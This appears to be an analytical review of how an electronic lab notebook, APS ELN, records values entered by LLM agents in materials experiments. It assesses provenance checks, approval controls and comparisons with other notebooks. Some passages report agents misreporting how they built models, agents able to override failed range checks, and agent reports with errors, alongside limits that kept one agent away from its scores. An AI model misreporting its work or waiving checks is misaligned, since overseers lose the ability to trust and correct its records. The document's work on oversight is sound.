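Penkov and Shen tested the redesign by having agents record two studies, one of a mirror made of cobalt and carbon and one of a hard coating, in empty notebooks. The agents stored 46 values, 45 read from files and one calculated by the server. The drift check flagged none of them.

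That result alone is weak evidence, because the check repeats the step that produced each value. A separate script that did not use the notebook's reading programs provided a better test:

| Stored values | Number | Agreement with the separate calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror: deposition and scan settings | 18 | Reproduced, with deposition settings within 0.0003% |
| Mirror: results of the fit | 4 | Practically identical |
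| Coating: deposition settings, force, cycles and wear rate | 15 | Within 0.0003% |
| Coating: heights measured from chosen areas | 2 | To 12 significant digits |
| Coating: hardness and stiffness | 2 | Exact match with the average of the dents |
| Coating: cross-sections of the worn track | 3 | Within 0.02% to 0.23% |
| Coating: friction | 1 | Within 0.5% to 4% |
| Coating: height measured automatically | 1 | Within 10% |

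In their summary, Penkov and Shen describe the last two values as correct "to within an order of magnitude", which would allow a tenfold error, but the errors in their detailed results are much smaller. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the separate script used a simpler method to choose which part of the data to measure.

The four fit results are less well established than the table suggests. They come from a fit file that an agent produced and attached, and the notebook doesn't link that file to the X-ray scan behind it. The separate calculation agreed to about 15 digits, which suggests that the script read the numbers from the fit file instead of fitting the scan again. The agreement is good evidence that the agent copied its results correctly, but not that the fit was right.

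The tests also did not include the people whose typing had caused most of the original gaps. Agents entered every value, following written instructions to take all numbers from files or formulas. Nobody has yet measured what happens over months of ordinary use, when a tired researcher can still type in a number by hand.

### The right file and the wrong rectangle

In the height measurements, a value can have perfect provenance and still be the wrong one to record. To measure a coating's thickness, an instrument maps the height of a partly coated surface. Someone marks one rectangle on the bare part and one on the coating, and the software subtracts one average height from the other.

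One of the maps gave 358 nanometres with the laboratory's standard rectangles and from 230 to 770 with other placements. Suppose an agent puts its rectangles in a bad place and stores 770. The record correctly identifies the file, the program, its version and the exact coordinates of both rectangles. The drift check repeats the measurement with the same rectangles and gets 770 again, because its formula, *x* = *r*(*f*, *s*), holds for any usable selection *s*, including a bad one.

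The mistake would spread to later work. If a colleague used 770 to calculate how fast the machine deposits material, and the true thickness was 358, she would overestimate the rate by a factor of 2.15. A coating she meant to be 100 nanometres thick would be only about 46.

Provenance still helps here because a reviewer can open the map and see where the rectangles are. If the notebook held only a typed "770" with no source, she could check it only by repeating the measurement. But somebody has to open the map and know where the rectangles could sensibly go. The laboratory could reduce the risk by fixing the standard rectangles in advance and sending any other selection to a second person for review.

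### Which fit counts?

Fitting an X-ray curve involves a similar choice that is harder to see. Penkov, Peng and Fu (2026), in *Teaching an LLM agent to fit XRR curves with X-Ray Calc 3*, compared agents' fits with an expert's. A number called a seed determines the random choices in the fitting program's search, so the same seed always produces the same fit. For one cobalt and carbon mirror, an agent's fit gave a roughness of 0.264 nanometres for the carbon layers and 0.433 for the cobalt layers. In the expert's fit, the carbon was rougher, at 0.558 nanometres compared with 0.246 for the cobalt.

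Both fits reproduced the main peaks in the measurement and gave the same layer spacing. Repeating the agent's fit with other seeds sometimes gave a result close to the expert's. In another case, an agent accepted a fit with the two values swapped, although the fit had passed all of the agent's own checks. The expert decided to stop scoring roughness because it was not possible to tell from one curve which layer was rougher.

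A notebook could record either fit with complete provenance. Later readers also need to know which fit the laboratory accepted and why, but APS ELN has no field for this. In the audit, the reason appeared only in the text of one agent-recorded study. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, wants researchers to keep a short record, as they work, of the choices that AI influenced, so that others can check them.

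An agent should probably not be the only author of such a record. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes a system whose agents build mathematical models from data, and it includes a manual check of 30 records that agents wrote about their models. The parameter types in the records were consistent with the scripts, but nine of the 30 records misreported where the model's structure came from, for example by crediting an analysis that the agent had run only after choosing the structure. The errors were evident from the execution logs. A researcher who accepts a fit could therefore write one sentence explaining her choice and link it to the fit, the scan and the log.

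### Who can overrule a failed check?

APS ELN gives an approver better evidence, but Penkov and Shen describe no separate approver. An agent can store a value, and other users can rely on it, without anyone else approving it.

The range checks come closest to an independent control because administrators set the limits, but the agent can waive the checks. If it submits a thickness of 319.4 metres, the server rejects the value, then accepts it if the agent resubmits it with an explicit override. The desktop program similarly prompts a person to confirm her own out-of-range entry. This catches slips by someone who reads the warning, but an agent that is confident in its mistake can set the override. The controls proposed at Jefferson Lab would not let a model silently waive a failed check.

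A scan for implausible values can find the overridden entry later. The notebook could also easily hold such a value in a waiting list until someone other than the writer accepts it. Few legitimate values should fall outside well-chosen limits, so reviewing them would take little time.

The notebook also overwrites values in place. If an agent replaces 358 with 770, the log can show that an account updated the value, but the notebook does not keep the 358. For regulated medical data, this would conflict with the legal duty to keep earlier entries readable. The loss is most serious for numbers that a person typed, which may be permanently lost once an agent replaces them. Someone can usually recover a number that came from a file by rereading the file, if they know which selection to use, and a calculated value retains copies of its old inputs.

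### A stricter division in the same laboratory

The laboratory separated duties more effectively in its mirror experiment. An agent wrote the instructions for a machine that deposited alternating layers of ruthenium and carbon, aiming for a spacing of 6.85 nanometres. The researchers decided beforehand that a mirror would pass if its spacing was within 3% of the target.

The agent's notebook account could read and write only one project, which was empty at the start. The agent could record its depositions there and attach the machine's files, but a person entered every measurement that determined its score. The notebook's server enforced these limits, so the agent could not change a bad result, leave it out or replace the calibration data.

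The first two mirrors failed, with spacings 20.5% and 19.6% too large, mainly because the machine deposited carbon about 30% faster than the outdated rate in the laboratory's records. After receiving the measurements, the agent corrected its instructions, and the next two mirrors missed the target by 2.26% and 0.79%.

Keeping the agent away from the scores was sensible, because its reports contained errors. For instance, it reported that part of a layer had been deposited in a run that deposited nothing. None of these errors reached the machine's instructions, but Penkov and colleagues point out that nobody deliberately tried to break through the boundary. They also fitted the measurements themselves, and Penkov's company sells both the control software and the notebook, so the scoring was not independent of the software's owner.

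This arrangement took little work because there were only four mirrors to score. If a larger project produced about 4,000 values, the laboratory could let the agent extract the numbers in its own project and have a person copy an approved set into the shared project.

### Five other notebooks

Penkov and Shen compared APS ELN with five other notebooks and research-data platforms by reading their documentation and source code:

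| System | Link from a number to its source | Version of the reading software | Earlier numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| eLabFTW | None | Not found | Log contains only the new value at each change |
| openBIS | To a dataset, which may contain several files | Not found | Logs changes |
| RSpace | None | Not found | Keeps a revision at each save |
| NOMAD | To an uploaded entry | Version of the whole platform only | Not kept |
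| Chemotion | None | Not found | Keeps a full revision at each save |
| APS ELN | To one file for each value | Recorded for each value | Overwritten |

APS ELN is the only one of the six that links each number to both its file and the version of the software that read it. Its owner chose the criteria after building a product to meet them, so the comparison is better evidence of how the systems differ than of which one is best. A feature marked "not found" may also exist in a module that nobody inspected. Chemotion, openBIS and RSpace all keep earlier numbers better than APS ELN does. Even eLabFTW's log may be enough to recover an old value, if an earlier entry recorded it as the new value.

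*K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a notebook that an agent writes as it works and whose history nobody can erase. Entries cite files by location, and a separate recorder tracks the files' digests, so the system can detect when a cited file has changed. The notebook's hash chain protects existing entries, but detecting a missing entry would still require an independent log.

The comparison leaves out approval, although some of the other systems offer more approval features than Penkov and Shen describe for APS ELN. According to ResearchSpace's *Signing and Witnessing*, the owner of an RSpace document can sign it and ask another member of the group to witness it. Both enter their passwords, and nobody can edit the document after the owner signs. To correct a mistake, someone has to copy the document and have the copy signed. This combines two-party review with a simple form of approval binding.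 But the owner picks the witness from a list and can also sign alone, so a laboratory that wants a witness for every document needs its own rule.

eLabFTW's *Traceability and auditability* describes signatures with a stated meaning, such as review or approval. The signature covers an export of the whole entry, and changing a single bit of that export makes it invalid. The signer unlocks a personal key with a passphrase, which must be kept from agents. The documentation does not require the signer to be someone other than the author.

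In either system, a witness to the coating study would approve a page that gives a thickness of 770 nanometres. The instrument's file might be attached to the page, but neither system links the number to the file or stores the rectangles with the number. To check the thickness, the witness would have to ask the author where the rectangles were, or measure the coating again.
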